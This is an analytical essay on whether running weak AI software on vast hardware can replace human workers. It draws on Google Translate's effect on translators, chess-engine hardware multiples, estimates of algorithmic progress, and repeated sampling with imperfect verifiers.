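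The zero for cooking comes from *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain's survey of robots, which Epoch AI published in February 2026. They found robots that could grill meat or make a sandwich, but none that had attempted a complete recipe such as pasta or salad.

Averaging these rows into one number of workers per chip would not make sense. Even a single person works at very different rates on different tasks. By Moravec's figures, the whole brain is at least $10^{14}$ times as powerful as its owner's mental arithmetic suggests. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) compares this to a child who has a $5,000 gaming computer but can't use most of its power when she needs a calculator, because her parents have locked it so that it only plays Minecraft.

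Most jobs also mix tasks from different rows. Suppose software can do four-fifths of the hours in a job, and a company wants to fill a million such jobs. It needs 200,000 people for the remaining fifth, however many chips it buys. If it can hire only 50,000, it can fill only 250,000 jobs, and any hardware beyond what those jobs need sits idle.

### Google's 40 million translators

Machine translation is probably the best historical test of the argument, because for many years the software was clearly worse than a professional translator but ran on an enormous scale. Turovsky (2016) reported in *Ten years of Google Translate* that the service had more than 500 million users and translated more than 100 billion words a day. Matching that volume would take 40 million professionals, each translating 2,500 words a day.

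Och had made a similar comparison for Google four years earlier, writing that its system translated in roughly a day what all the world's professional translators produced in a year. In the same post he said nothing beats a human translator for nuanced or critical work. So by volume alone, poor software had already done the work of tens of millions of people.

But hardly any of this volume replaced paid work. Och's comparison gives a rough limit on how much did. If the whole profession took a year to produce what Google produced in a day, then paid translators produced about one word for every 365 of Google's. Applied to the 2016 volume, that ratio puts all paid translation at the output of about 160,000 people, each translating 250 days a year. Even if Google had taken over all of it, it would have replaced only that many translators, not 40 million.

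Nobody would have taken most of the other words to a professional. Divided evenly, 100 billion words a day is 200 words per user, about as much as a menu or a few messages. The phrase people most often translate is "Thank you", and "How are you?" and "I love you" are also near the top (Yao 2026, *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate*). At an assumed price of ten cents a word, professional translators would have cost $3.65 trillion a year for the volume of 2016. They couldn't have translated that much anyway (*Google Translate*, on the industry blog Global by Design).

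The extra translations still had some value. Turovsky mentions a community in Canada that used the service to help a refugee family feel at home, and no interpreter could have been present for every conversation. A translation is worth somewhere between nothing and a professional's fee to its user, and presumably much closer to nothing for people who would never have hired a professional. Multiplying the volume of translation by a translator's wage therefore overstates its value, probably by a lot.

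The volume isn't a very stable measure either. Yao reports about 1 trillion words a month across Translate and several other Google products, or 33 billion a day. At the same 2,500 words per translator per day, that is the work of 13 million translators, down from 40 million in 2016, although the number of users has about doubled and the software is much better. Google has probably changed what it counts.

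### What happened to the real translators

Software with the output of 40 million translators was not a full substitute for professionals. If it had been, the profession would have disappeared almost at once, but the actual effect was slower and smaller. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labor markets in the United States after 2010, when Google Translate came out as an app. Translator employment was weaker in places that used Google Translate more, and a second statistical method meant to separate cause from coincidence supported the result. A later summary, *Lost in translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025), adds that better machine translation reduced demand for foreign language skills in general.

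According to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, Google Translate slowed the profession's growth. This is compatible with the study, which compares places with each other, so the national total could have kept rising. The larger losses came later, as newer AI products went further than Google Translate. The number of translators has fallen markedly in the last five years, and their share of US employment is now almost 20% below its peak.

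In 2012, Google already had far more translation capacity than all human translators combined, so a shortage of hardware can't explain why translators kept most of their work for years afterwards. The poor quality of Google's translations is a better explanation. The national employment figures fit this explanation well, but they don't prove it, because other things also affect employment.

The claim that much work tolerates mediocre quality is true of most translation by volume, but less true of the translation people pay for. A tourist can work out what a badly translated menu means, but a company selling abroad loses customers if its website reads badly, and a court can't use a contract with a missing "not". Poor software can still hurt the people who do the paid work. The Financial Times notes that inferior tools often reduce demand for new work and make it seem less valuable, even when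 they don't replace specialists immediately.

### Lanier's objection

The argument so far takes the quality of software as given and is about what more hardware adds. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, thought that software quality would hardly improve. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) called it the "Great Shame of computer science" that programmers don't seem able to write much better software as computers get much faster. If anything, he thought, programs become slower and more bloated until they use up the new capacity.

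His example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop for searching. Around 1990 it took an hour. In 2000, on a far faster laptop with a far bigger disk, it had to run overnight. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the new laptop had many more files to index and may well have indexed more of them per hour. The program took longer because disk capacity had grown faster than disk reading speed, so a faster processor did not help much. AI chips have the same problem today when their memory can't supply data fast enough.

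Lanier also gave a reason to doubt that inefficiency is a constant. For many programs, a problem twice as large takes much more than twice as long. For example, a program might plan a delivery round by trying every possible order of the stops. With 10 stops there are about 3.6 million orders. With 17 there are about 98 million times as many, so a company with 100 million times the hardware could plan a round of 17 stops instead of 10 in the same time. A driver with a map would find a reasonable route for 17 stops in a few minutes. The number of human planners that the hardware replaces therefore falls as the round gets longer, and soon drops below one. Better software could avoid the problem by looking for a good route instead of the best one.

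Lanier also complained that software is brittle. It needs perfect conditions in a messy world, and one small incompatibility can stop a whole system. He concluded that if hardware kept improving and software stayed mediocre, almost everyone alive would be busy looking after computers, on what he called "a planet of helpdesks". In that future, running bad software on a great deal of hardware would add to the work people have to do.

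The inventor Ray Kurzweil answered Lanier in a 2001 essay on the website Edge. In 1985, he wrote, $5,000 bought a speech recognition program that knew 1,000 words and needed three hours of training. By 2001, a $50 program knew 100,000 words and needed five minutes. He estimated that the productivity of software development doubled about every six years, while processors doubled their performance for the price every year. He thereby conceded much of Lanier's point, since over 30 years those rates make programmers 32 times as productive but give hardware about a billion times the performance for the price. Kurzweil's better reply was that methods such as neural networks, which learn from examples, can become more complex without becoming as brittle as handwritten rules.

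Later events support that reply. According to Yao, Google Translate started in 2006 with statistics learned from large amounts of text, moved to neural networks in 2016 and now uses Google's Gemini models. At each step, engineers used computing and data to train a better program rather than writing better grammar rules. Speech recognition and translation were early examples of how much of the field would later work. Lanier had admitted that both were improving, but he treated them as exceptions.

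He was right about some of his other claims. He wrote that faster hardware would not overcome software's problems "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements", and the methods behind today's models arguably are such achievements. Trained models are less brittle in some ways, but their errors can be harder to spot. A misspelled word no longer stops a translation program, but the program may produce a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning, which a reader is less likely to notice than a crash.

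### Why the zeros are where they are

Computers turned out to be able to learn translation from examples. Moravec explained in 1988 why other tasks would take longer. He wrote that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. This is now known as Moravec's paradox. The usual explanation is that seeing and moving evolved over hundreds of millions of years, but people invented written calculation only within the last ten thousand years.

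In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec (2000) describes a clerk who handles a few simple symbols and has to ignore the smell of the ink, the noise down the hall and any family worries. The work is hard mainly because the clerk has to suppress so much of the mind. A few cogwheels in a seventeenth-century calculator could add better than a person because they did only the addition.

The counts of AI workers are highest for office work, partly because people use only a small part of their brains for it, and not very well, so even a wasteful program can compete. People are close to their best at perception and movement, which they do almost without effort, so those abilities are harder for a program to match.

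Moravec thought weak hardware was part of the problem. McCarthy and others believed existing computers were sufficient, which Moravec found plausible for reasoning but "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears deliver megabytes of raw data every second.

Hardware has improved greatly since then, but robots still struggle in ordinary surroundings. For *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026), Quanta Magazine asked researchers behind Atlas and Digit, two leading humanoid robots, whether their machines could handle any staircase or doorway. One answered "Not reliably", and the other didn't think the problem was totally solved. According to Stanford's AI Index, as reported in eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, the best method had an 89.4% success rate on a benchmark of controlled robot tasks, but on a benchmark of 1,000 realistic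 household activities, the best team fully completed only 12.4% of the tasks.

Rivière and Denain's survey shows the difference between a slow robot and one that can't do the job. In an hour-long demonstration, a humanoid robot from the company Figure sorted packages at about a quarter of an average worker's speed. If it ran 20 hours a day at that rate, it would do five hours of a person's work, so a warehouse could make up for its slowness with more robots. The most advanced furniture assembly demonstration in the survey was a robot at Berkeley that holds wooden planks in position while a person does all the screwing, so adding more of these robots would not remove the need for people.

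Better software can make a machine useful for tasks it would otherwise always fail, as an experiment by the robotics company Physical Intelligence illustrates. The company tested its robots on a set of household tasks, including opening a lock with a key. A general model for images and text, which had been trained on these tasks but had no broader training on robots, succeeded at none of them. The company's own model, which had that broader training, succeeded 52% of the time on average. Running the first model on more chips would only have produced more failures, because the computing power had to go into training before it could help.

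## How much hardware is better software worth?

Some weak programs fail at a task on any number of chips, but many others succeed and simply use too many. For those, researchers can express a software improvement as an amount of hardware. They find out how much computing the older and the newer program need for a result of the same quality, and divide:

$$\text{hardware multiple} = \frac{\text{computing the older program needs}}{\text{computing the newer program needs}}$$

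Suppose an accounting firm's old program takes 300 chip-hours to check a batch of tax returns, and a new one finds the same errors in 100. Switching to the new program is worth as much as tripling the hardware, because the firm can now check three times as many returns on the chips it already has. This also triples the firm's number of AI workers for that task.

### Deep Blue's level on a home computer

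Chess suits this measurement because programs have played it for decades and the Elo rating puts them all on one scale. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%, counting a draw as half a win.

Deep Blue had 30 processors and 480 special-purpose chess chips, but its program was simple by today's standards. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) worked out how much of that hardware a better program would have made unnecessary. He took Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, and limited the number of positions it could examine, as a slower computer would. He ran 10,000 simulated games among Stockfish, slower versions of it and older programs. Then he used old benchmarks to estimate which processors could have examined that many positions within tournament time limits.

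Stockfish reached Kasparov's rating of 2,850 with 68 MIPS. An Intel 486 processor from 1994 runs at about 70 MIPS, so an ordinary desktop computer with the right program could have matched the world champion three years before Deep Blue beat him.

Moravec estimated that a general-purpose computer would have needed 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue. That would make Stockfish worth about 44,000 times the hardware, yet Hippke's own figure is only 100 to 1,000 times. The multiple depends as much on the old program as on the new one, and Hippke compared Stockfish with the best home-computer programs of each year, which apparently got much more out of each instruction than Deep Blue did.

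Hippke corrected the date a year later in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021). He used published measurements of how fast Stockfish runs on old processors instead of inferring its speed from MIPS. By these figures, Stockfish would have reached Kasparov's level on a 1997 home computer, while the actual PC programs reached it around 2006.

Even the corrected date is rough. Hippke allows for an error of "a factor of a few" in matching the older years to computer speeds. Interpolating between his measurements, Stockfish needs about 86,000 positions per move to play at Kasparov's level, and by one of his benchmarks a 1995 Pentium would examine that many in 14 seconds. Deep Blue examined that many in less than half a millisecond, a gap far larger than Hippke's possible error, although Stockfish and Deep Blue do different amounts of work on each position.

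### Why the multiple changes with the speed of the machine

Hippke repeatedly halved the number of positions that Stockfish could examine and recorded how much its rating fell. These are some of his results:

| Positions examined per move | Rating | Points lost in the latest halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 | |
| 8.7 million | 3288 | 14 |
| 4.4 million | 3268 | 20 |
| 2.2 million | 3240 | 28 |
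| 1.1 million | 3205 | 35 |
| 137,000 | 2977 | 53 |
| 68,000 | 2802 | 175 |
| 8,500 | 2238 | 201 |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 335 |

The advantage from doubling a program's computing shrinks as the programs get faster, though the values vary somewhat. A program with twice the computing scores about 87% against its slower copy at the slow end and 52% at the fast end.

Suppose a programmer makes Stockfish 97 points stronger without using more computing. At 1.1 million positions per move, the old version would need 16 times the hardware to catch up. At 4,300 positions per move, it would need only about 20% more hardware to match the same improvement.

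This partly explains why Hippke found a smaller gap between old and new programs on very old computers. He also expected the gains to run out, and guessed that on such slow machines better programs would never be worth more than about a 1,000-fold increase in hardware.

Programs based on neural networks lose more when they move to old hardware. Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network, reached about 3,000 points on a 1990s Pentium, but Stockfish needed only about half as much computing to do the same. That twofold difference is small compared with a factor of several hundred. A bigger problem is that some networks don't fit on an old machine at all. If a future AI program likewise needs a new type of chip, older chips won't increase the number of copies that can run.

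Neural networks also make it harder to say what counts as software, because developers can use more computing in training so that the program needs less later. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained programs to play Hex, a game where each player tries to connect opposite sides of a board. With about ten times as much training, a program could play equally well using a fifteenth of the search during the game, and this trade-off held until the program hardly searched at all.

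The exchange seems less favorable for language models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, quotes an Epoch AI estimate that 10 to 100 times as much training computing cuts the computing needed to run a model about tenfold. If 10 times is enough, the extra training uses nine times the computing of the original training run and saves nine-tenths of the computing needed to run the model. It therefore saves computing overall if running the original model over its lifetime would take more than 10 times the computing used to train it. If 100 times is needed, that threshold rises to 110 times. A model that does the work of millions of people may well pass either threshold, but the saving comes from using more hardware earlier, during training, rather than from a new idea.

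### Estimates for language models

For language models, researchers have to compare programs that differ in size, training data and purpose. They get quite different results depending on what they hold constant.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) compared 231 models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how much computing it takes to train a model to predict text with a given accuracy. According to Tadepalli, who collects several such estimates, this amount halved every 8.4 months, which means it fell by a factor of 2.7 each year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, equivalent to a yearly factor between 6.3 and 1.8. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found nearly the same rate for programs that recognise images, with a halving every nine months.

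Researchers can't easily identify which innovation produced the gain by statistically comparing finished models. In *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) therefore retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated the results to the largest training runs. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.2-fold a year, which is not far from the statistical estimates.

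But most of that gain comes from innovations that help more in larger training runs, which account for a factor of 2,700. The rest is a factor of 2.6 over the whole eleven years, or about 9% a year. As with Stockfish, those who already have the fastest machines gain the most, so a university that adopted the same innovations for a small model would have gained much less than the largest companies did. Part of the apparent software progress therefore exists only because hardware grew at the same time.

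Text prediction is also an indirect measure of usefulness. Benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, are closer to real work, but models improve so fast that a test that was too hard for one generation may be too easy for the next. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by putting models and tests on a common scale. If one model has scores on tests A and B, and another has scores on tests B and C, test B links A and C.

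Tadepalli reports that the researchers attributed 0.30 points of yearly progress on this scale to software and 0.27 to computing. If training computing grew 4.5-fold a year, the rate he uses elsewhere, a year of software progress was worth a 5.3-fold increase in training computing. This is higher than the estimates based on text prediction, probably because benchmark scores also reflect later stages of training that teach a model to follow instructions or reason through a problem. Epoch AI, where several of the researchers work, describes the method as an early attempt.

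To count AI workers, we need to know how much computing it takes to run a finished model, which none of these estimates measures directly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) comes closer by tracking the price of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. It uses open-weight models, which any company can download and run, so competition should keep prices fairly close to costs. After subtracting the effect of better hardware, it finds that the price fell 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

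| Estimate | What stays constant | Yearly software gain |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, without size-dependent gains | Performance at any size of training run | 1.1 times |
| Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, all gains | Performance in the largest training runs | 2.2 times |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Accuracy at recognising images | 2.5 times |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Accuracy at predicting text | 2.7 times |
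| Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues | Score on science questions, for running a model | 3.2 times |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Position on a combined benchmark scale | About 5 times |

Compounded over five years, the lowest rate lets the same chips do the work of about 1.5 times as many people, while a rate of 3.2 lets them do the work of about 350 times as many.

The estimate of 3.2 deserves the most weight here because it concerns running models rather than training them, but the evidence for it is weak. It covers only a small set of models from April 2024 to November 2025. A rerun on other benchmarks, described in the discussion of *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, gave somewhat similar but much noisier results, and the top range of scores contained only two data points. Tadepalli gives this estimate half the weight in his average and splits the rest among three others,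 which gives a gain of 2.5 times a year. He considers any gain from 1.5 to 7.5 times a year compatible with the evidence.

### What a thirteenfold fall in price includes

Some estimates are much larger. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, by Roodman and Bye (Epoch AI, September 2026), estimates that the price of AI is falling 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two.

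Better software is only one of several reasons that price falls. New chips do more computing per dollar, sellers can accept a smaller profit, and developers can use more computing to train a model so that it needs less to run. In distillation, for example, a large model produces training examples for a small, cheap model. In overtraining, a developer trains a small model for much longer than would be economical if training were the only cost.

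Gundlach and colleagues' results give a rough idea of the proportions. They attribute a 1.3-fold yearly fall in prices to hardware and a 3.2-fold fall to software. Dividing both out of 13 leaves a factor of about 3.1:

$$13 \approx 1.3 \times 3.2 \times 3.1$$

On a logarithmic scale, where factors add up, hardware makes up about a tenth of the total, and software and everything else each make up a little under half. This split is only an illustration, because the 13-fold figure comes from a different set of prices. The uncertainty about software alone also means that the factor for everything else could be anywhere from 1.5 to 6.5.

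Price declines for a single task vary even more. Epoch AI earlier found that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Some of the largest rates may come from short periods. A tenfold fall in four months, for instance, is a yearly rate of 1,000-fold, even if the price then stops changing.

*The Price of Progress* also cites a measure called cost-of-pass, the average cost of one correct answer. If an attempt costs 10 cents and succeeds a quarter of the time, the cost-of-pass is 40 cents. This cost fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems, but only 3.23-fold a year on AIME 2024, a harder mathematics competition. It can also drop suddenly when a cheap model starts to pass a test it used to fail. A single rate for all of AI is therefore a poor guide to how fast the cost of any particular job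 will fall.

The best results have also become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues point out that much of the progress on benchmarks was possible only with costlier models. Matching last year's best results gets cheaper, but the best results available now may cost more than last year's did, so a company that always uses the newest model may never spend less.

Only the part of a price drop that comes from better software increases the number of AI workers a given stock of chips can supply. Suppose a translation agency owns enough chips to run 2,000 AI translators. If software becomes 3.2 times as efficient in a year, the same chips can run 6,400. If the agency instead rents its computing and the provider cuts its profit in half, the agency can afford more translators, but the world's chips can't do any more translation than before.

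### Chips that suit agents better

The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold, and the gap seems to come from chip design rather than better software. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* bases the comparison on chip sales and an index of how well each type of chip runs AI models. The index covers memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic, and it applies the same assumed load to old and new chips. If programmers had found a way for an H200 to serve twice as many agents, the 4.6-fold figure would not include that gain.

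Software still has room to improve, and those gains would add to this. SemiAnalysis describes programs that move part of an agent's stored text from the chip's fast memory to ordinary memory or a disk and bring it back when needed. This can let the same chip keep more sessions open, but the processor has to wait if the program doesn't bring the text back in time. Inefficient software may have been one reason the GB300 delivered only about half the calculated throughput with Kimi K3.

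Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf* measures the whole system by replaying real coding sessions, some of which grow beyond 100,000 tokens. A buyer who wants to know how many agents a data center can serve needs this kind of test. But measuring how much of an improvement comes from software requires keeping the chip the same and changing only the programs around the model.

### The same model with two scores

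The ordinary software around a model, called a scaffold or harness, can also change which tasks the model completes. It controls which tools the model can use and how much of its earlier work the model can access at each step.

In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) gave one model two scores on the same day. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models, and 99.9% with another of the foundation's harnesses, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

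The 37-point difference comes from the harness, since the model was the same. This may be because an agent in an unfamiliar environment has to remember what it has tried, and OpenAI's features help it keep the useful parts. The higher score is relevant to anyone who would use the model with those features, but the lower one is better for comparing models from different companies.

The two scores aren't enough to convert this improvement into an equivalent amount of hardware. That would require giving the model with the Standard harness more and more computing power until it also scored 99.9%. If it needed 50 times as much, the better harness would be worth 50 times the hardware. If its score levelled off at 80%, no amount of extra hardware would match the better harness.

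### When there is no multiple

Better software can be valued as a multiple of hardware only if the older program could match the newer one's result with enough computing. This is uncertain even in chess. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* addresses the AI researcher Paul Christiano's question about how old programs would perform on modern computers. In it, Hippke describes searching a large rating list for such a test and finding none, because the list's operators had tested old programs on old machines.

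In his earlier table, the last four doublings of Stockfish's computing power added 35, 28, 20 and 14 points. If each further doubling adds about 70% as much as the one before, all future doublings together will add about 33 points. Stockfish 11 is about 150 points stronger than Stockfish 8 on the same computer, so Stockfish 8 would never catch up. However, one commenter on Hippke's rerun suspected that chess programmers had mistaken slow but steady gains for a ceiling before. If the gains continue without a limit, enough computing power would let Stockfish 8 catch up, but it could take a machine too large for anyone to build.

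The problem is much clearer when a program can't do a task. For example, the general model failed every one of Physical Intelligence's household tasks, so it has no hardware multiple relative to the company's own model.

Tadepalli treats efficiency and capability, his term for task range, as separate kinds of progress in AI research. He rejects the common simplification that enough weak researchers equal one strong researcher. That simplification implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

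In Tadepalli's model, people must do every task that AI can't, and all the tasks contribute to a common result. However much computing the company has, its research output cannot exceed

$$\frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

where $L$ is the number of human researchers and $\alpha$ is the share of tasks that AI can do. The remaining number, $\sigma$, describes how far more of one task can make up for less of another. At zero, it can't at all, so AI that does four-fifths of the tasks raises output at most fivefold. Tadepalli's main calculation uses 0.61, so plentiful results on some tasks partly compensate for a shortage on others.

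| Share of tasks AI can do | Most that unlimited computing can multiply output, $\sigma = 0$ | Same, $\sigma = 0.61$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 62 times |
| 95% | 20 times | About 2,200 times |
| 99% | 100 times | About 134,000 times |

For 1,000 researchers to produce as much as 100 million, output has to rise 100,000-fold. AI must then be able to do about 98.9% of the tasks if $\sigma$ is 0.61, the more generous value, and 99.999% if $\sigma$ is zero. Nobody has measured $\sigma$ for AI research, and Tadepalli takes 0.61 from a model of the wider economy, so the exact thresholds deserve little trust. But at either value, a program that can do only half the tasks falls far short of the 100,000-fold increase, even if it runs on every chip in the world.

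Software that can do a wider range of tasks isn't enough by itself either. If 1,000 researchers have chips that do the work of another 1,000, together they can do the work of at most 2,000, however many tasks the software can do. More efficient software raises this limit because the same chips can then do the work of more people.

Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon to estimate how fast the share of tasks that AI can do grows. The horizon is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that a model completes half the time. He assumes that a model can do every task below a certain length and none above it. From METR's tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. This estimate depends on a fit to just 15 tasks longer than four hours, and other choices of data give estimates from 30% to 73%. METR's tasks also have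 clear goals and automatic scoring, which much research lacks.

Task length is a convenient measure of difficulty, but models don't all acquire abilities in the same order. According to Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on its combined index and set a record in mathematics, but trails Fable by 164 to 167 on the software engineering version of the index. Which program is better may therefore depend on the department of a company using it, and a single hardware multiple between the two programs would not show this.

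Tadepalli then asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. In his model, this requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. Both did in 49% of his simulations, though he warns that this is not the probability of such acceleration happening. Efficiency was the slower of the two in 80% of the simulations. The efficiency estimates disagree, and knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty in this result, more than all the other inputs together.

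He also assumes that quality and cost are interchangeable within a task, so doing it very well counts the same as doing it adequately for less money. This may be close enough for translating a menu, but it fails for a contract, because a thousand cheap translations with the same mistake are worth no more than one.

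## Can repeated attempts make up for unreliable software?

An unreliable program doesn't always repeat its mistakes. A language model picks each token partly at random, so two attempts at the same job can turn out differently. Somebody with plenty of hardware can therefore run a poor program many times and keep a result that works.

Suppose a program succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, so $k$ attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

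$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If a program repairs a software bug correctly 1% of the time, ten attempts have about a 10% chance of including a correct repair. The chance rises to 63% with a hundred attempts and to 99% with 459.

If the company can recognise a correct repair without effort and stops at the first one, it needs 100 attempts on average. Chips that can run 100 million copies of this program then produce as many repairs as 1 million copies of a program that never fails. In this case, unreliability only divides the effective number of workers by a constant, as inefficiency does.

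Repeated attempts can make up for unreliable software only if the program has a real chance of success, its attempts don't all fail for the same reason, and there is a way to tell correct repairs from incorrect ones.

### Averages hide the hopeless cases

If $p$ is zero, the formula gives zero for any number of attempts. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran language models up to 10,000 times on each problem and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the eight models of the Pythia family solved no problems in 10,000 attempts at each. The researchers suspect that these models had seen too little code in training. Ten thousand failures on a problem don't prove that $p$ is exactly zero, but if $p$ were 0.03%, all 10,000 attempts would fail only 5% of the time.

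A low average success rate can also come from a few easy problems and many that the model almost never solves. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, succeeded in 0.02% of its attempts on CodeContests. If its chance of success had been the same on every problem, it would have solved about 86% of them with 10,000 attempts at each. It solved 7.1%, which is still more than 300 times its single-attempt rate.

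Stronger models show the same pattern. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) reanalysed attempts by Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct at 128 mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. On average, the model got a problem right on 27% of attempts. The table compares the formula's predictions from that average with Iyengar's figure for ten attempts and Brown and colleagues' figures for more.

| Attempts per problem | Coverage if all problems were equally hard | Measured coverage |
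|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 27% |
| 10 | 96% | 61% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 82.9% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 98.4% |

The model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems, which is why ten attempts do so much worse than the average suggests. But 10,000 attempts solved all but two of the problems, using a thousand times as much computing as ten attempts.

Some of those late successes may be luck, because attempts are graded only on the final answer. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, got 0.27% of its attempts right on MATH, but with 10,000 attempts per problem it answered 57% of the problems correctly at least once. It seems unlikely that it worked out most of those answers. Luck seems a weaker explanation for Llama's successes. Brown and colleagues read 105 of its solutions with correct final answers on an easier set of problems, and over 90% had valid reasoning.

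### Different models fail on the same problems

Adding a second model helps less when both models struggle with the same problems, as Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B mostly do. Iyengar found that their success rates across the MATH problems have a correlation of 0.80, and that on 38 of the 128 problems, each model succeeds less than 5% of the time. Splitting the attempts between the two models raised coverage by 1.6 percentage points, compared with the roughly 5 points expected if their failures were independent.

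Larger and more varied groups of programs also share weaknesses. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from software projects, and Iyengar counted 26 that none of 175 submitted systems had solved. Faulty tests may explain a few of these. In a related set, SWE-bench Lite, Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems have tests that give inconsistent results for the same repair. The other unsolved problems are a reason not to treat 175 programs, or 175 million copies of one program, as that many independent chances of finding a solution.

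### Recognising the right answer

Coverage counts a problem as solved even if nobody can tell which of the 10,000 answers is correct. A user who needs one answer also needs a verifier, a way to tell right answers from wrong ones without a person redoing the work. For a computer program, the verifier could be a set of tests that run it on known inputs. For a mathematical proof, it could be Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before.

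Most verifiers make mistakes. Suppose one accepts a right answer with probability $t$ and a wrong one with probability $f$, and the system submits a random answer from those it accepts. An attempt then passes with probability $s = tp + f(1-p)$, and Iyengar shows that $k$ attempts lead to a correct submission with probability

$$\frac{tp}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^k\right)$$

As the number of attempts grows, the part in brackets approaches 1, because the verifier eventually accepts an answer. The fraction in front is the share of accepted answers that are right. It stays the same however many attempts are made, so more hardware can't raise the result above it. The table shows this limit for a verifier that accepts every right answer.

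| Chance that an attempt is right | Accepts 0.1% of wrong answers | Accepts 1% | Accepts 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 99% | 91% |
| 1% | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |

If the verifier wrongly accepts one bad repair in a hundred, the chance of success from 459 attempts is 50%, not the expected 99%. A program that is right half the time would do very well with the same verifier. Weak software therefore needs more accurate checking than good software, which buyers of hardware can easily overlook. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same relation for models that learn from their own accepted answers. The less capable the model, the larger the share of those answers that are wrong.

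Tests can also miss more of a better model's mistakes. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, using a fuller set of tests to identify the correct programs. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o, a much stronger one. A strong model's mistakes are presumably smaller and easier to miss. A company that upgrades its model therefore can't assume that its old tests are still strict enough.

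Filtering can also reduce the number of problems solved if there are few attempts to choose from. A software agent that made one attempt at each problem in SWE-bench Verified solved 32.5% of them. Discarding the repairs that a language model flagged as doubtful lowered this to 25.1%, because the filter threw out correct repairs and there were no other attempts to replace them.

Errors are more serious when a system keeps its results and builds on them. According to *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on discovery by AI, wrong results can accumulate faster than new correct ones if the verifier's false-acceptance rate stays fixed. If the model then learns from the stored results, it can repeat and reinforce those errors.

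### Votes and judges

When no test can check the answers, a system can take a majority vote by submitting the most common one. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 17, and a model gives 17 on 30% of its attempts, 12 on 40%, and various other numbers on the rest. With a thousand attempts, 12 wins the vote almost every time, so the extra computing cuts the chance of a correct answer from 30% to almost zero. If no wrong answer had come up more than 10% of the time, the vote would have picked 17 almost every time.

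Majority voting helps on problems where the most common answer is right and hurts on the others. Once there are enough votes to establish the most common answer, more votes don't help. Brown and colleagues tested majority voting, a reward model (a model trained to score answers) and a combination of the two on MATH problems with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct attempt) rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the largest improvement from any selection method was from 40.5% to 41.4% of problems answered correctly. For the hardest problems, the model produced correct answers that none of the methods could identify.

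Another option is to have a language model judge each answer. Iyengar used verdicts from eight such judges on 11,015 wrong answers to another selection of MATH problems, and a third of the answers were accepted by at least six judges. Asking more judges repeats the mistake in those cases. Replacing one verdict with the majority of nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. The system submitted correct answers about as often as before. On graduate-level science questions, however, using nine verdicts cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the system's success rate by 4.8 percentage points when it had 64 answers to choose from.

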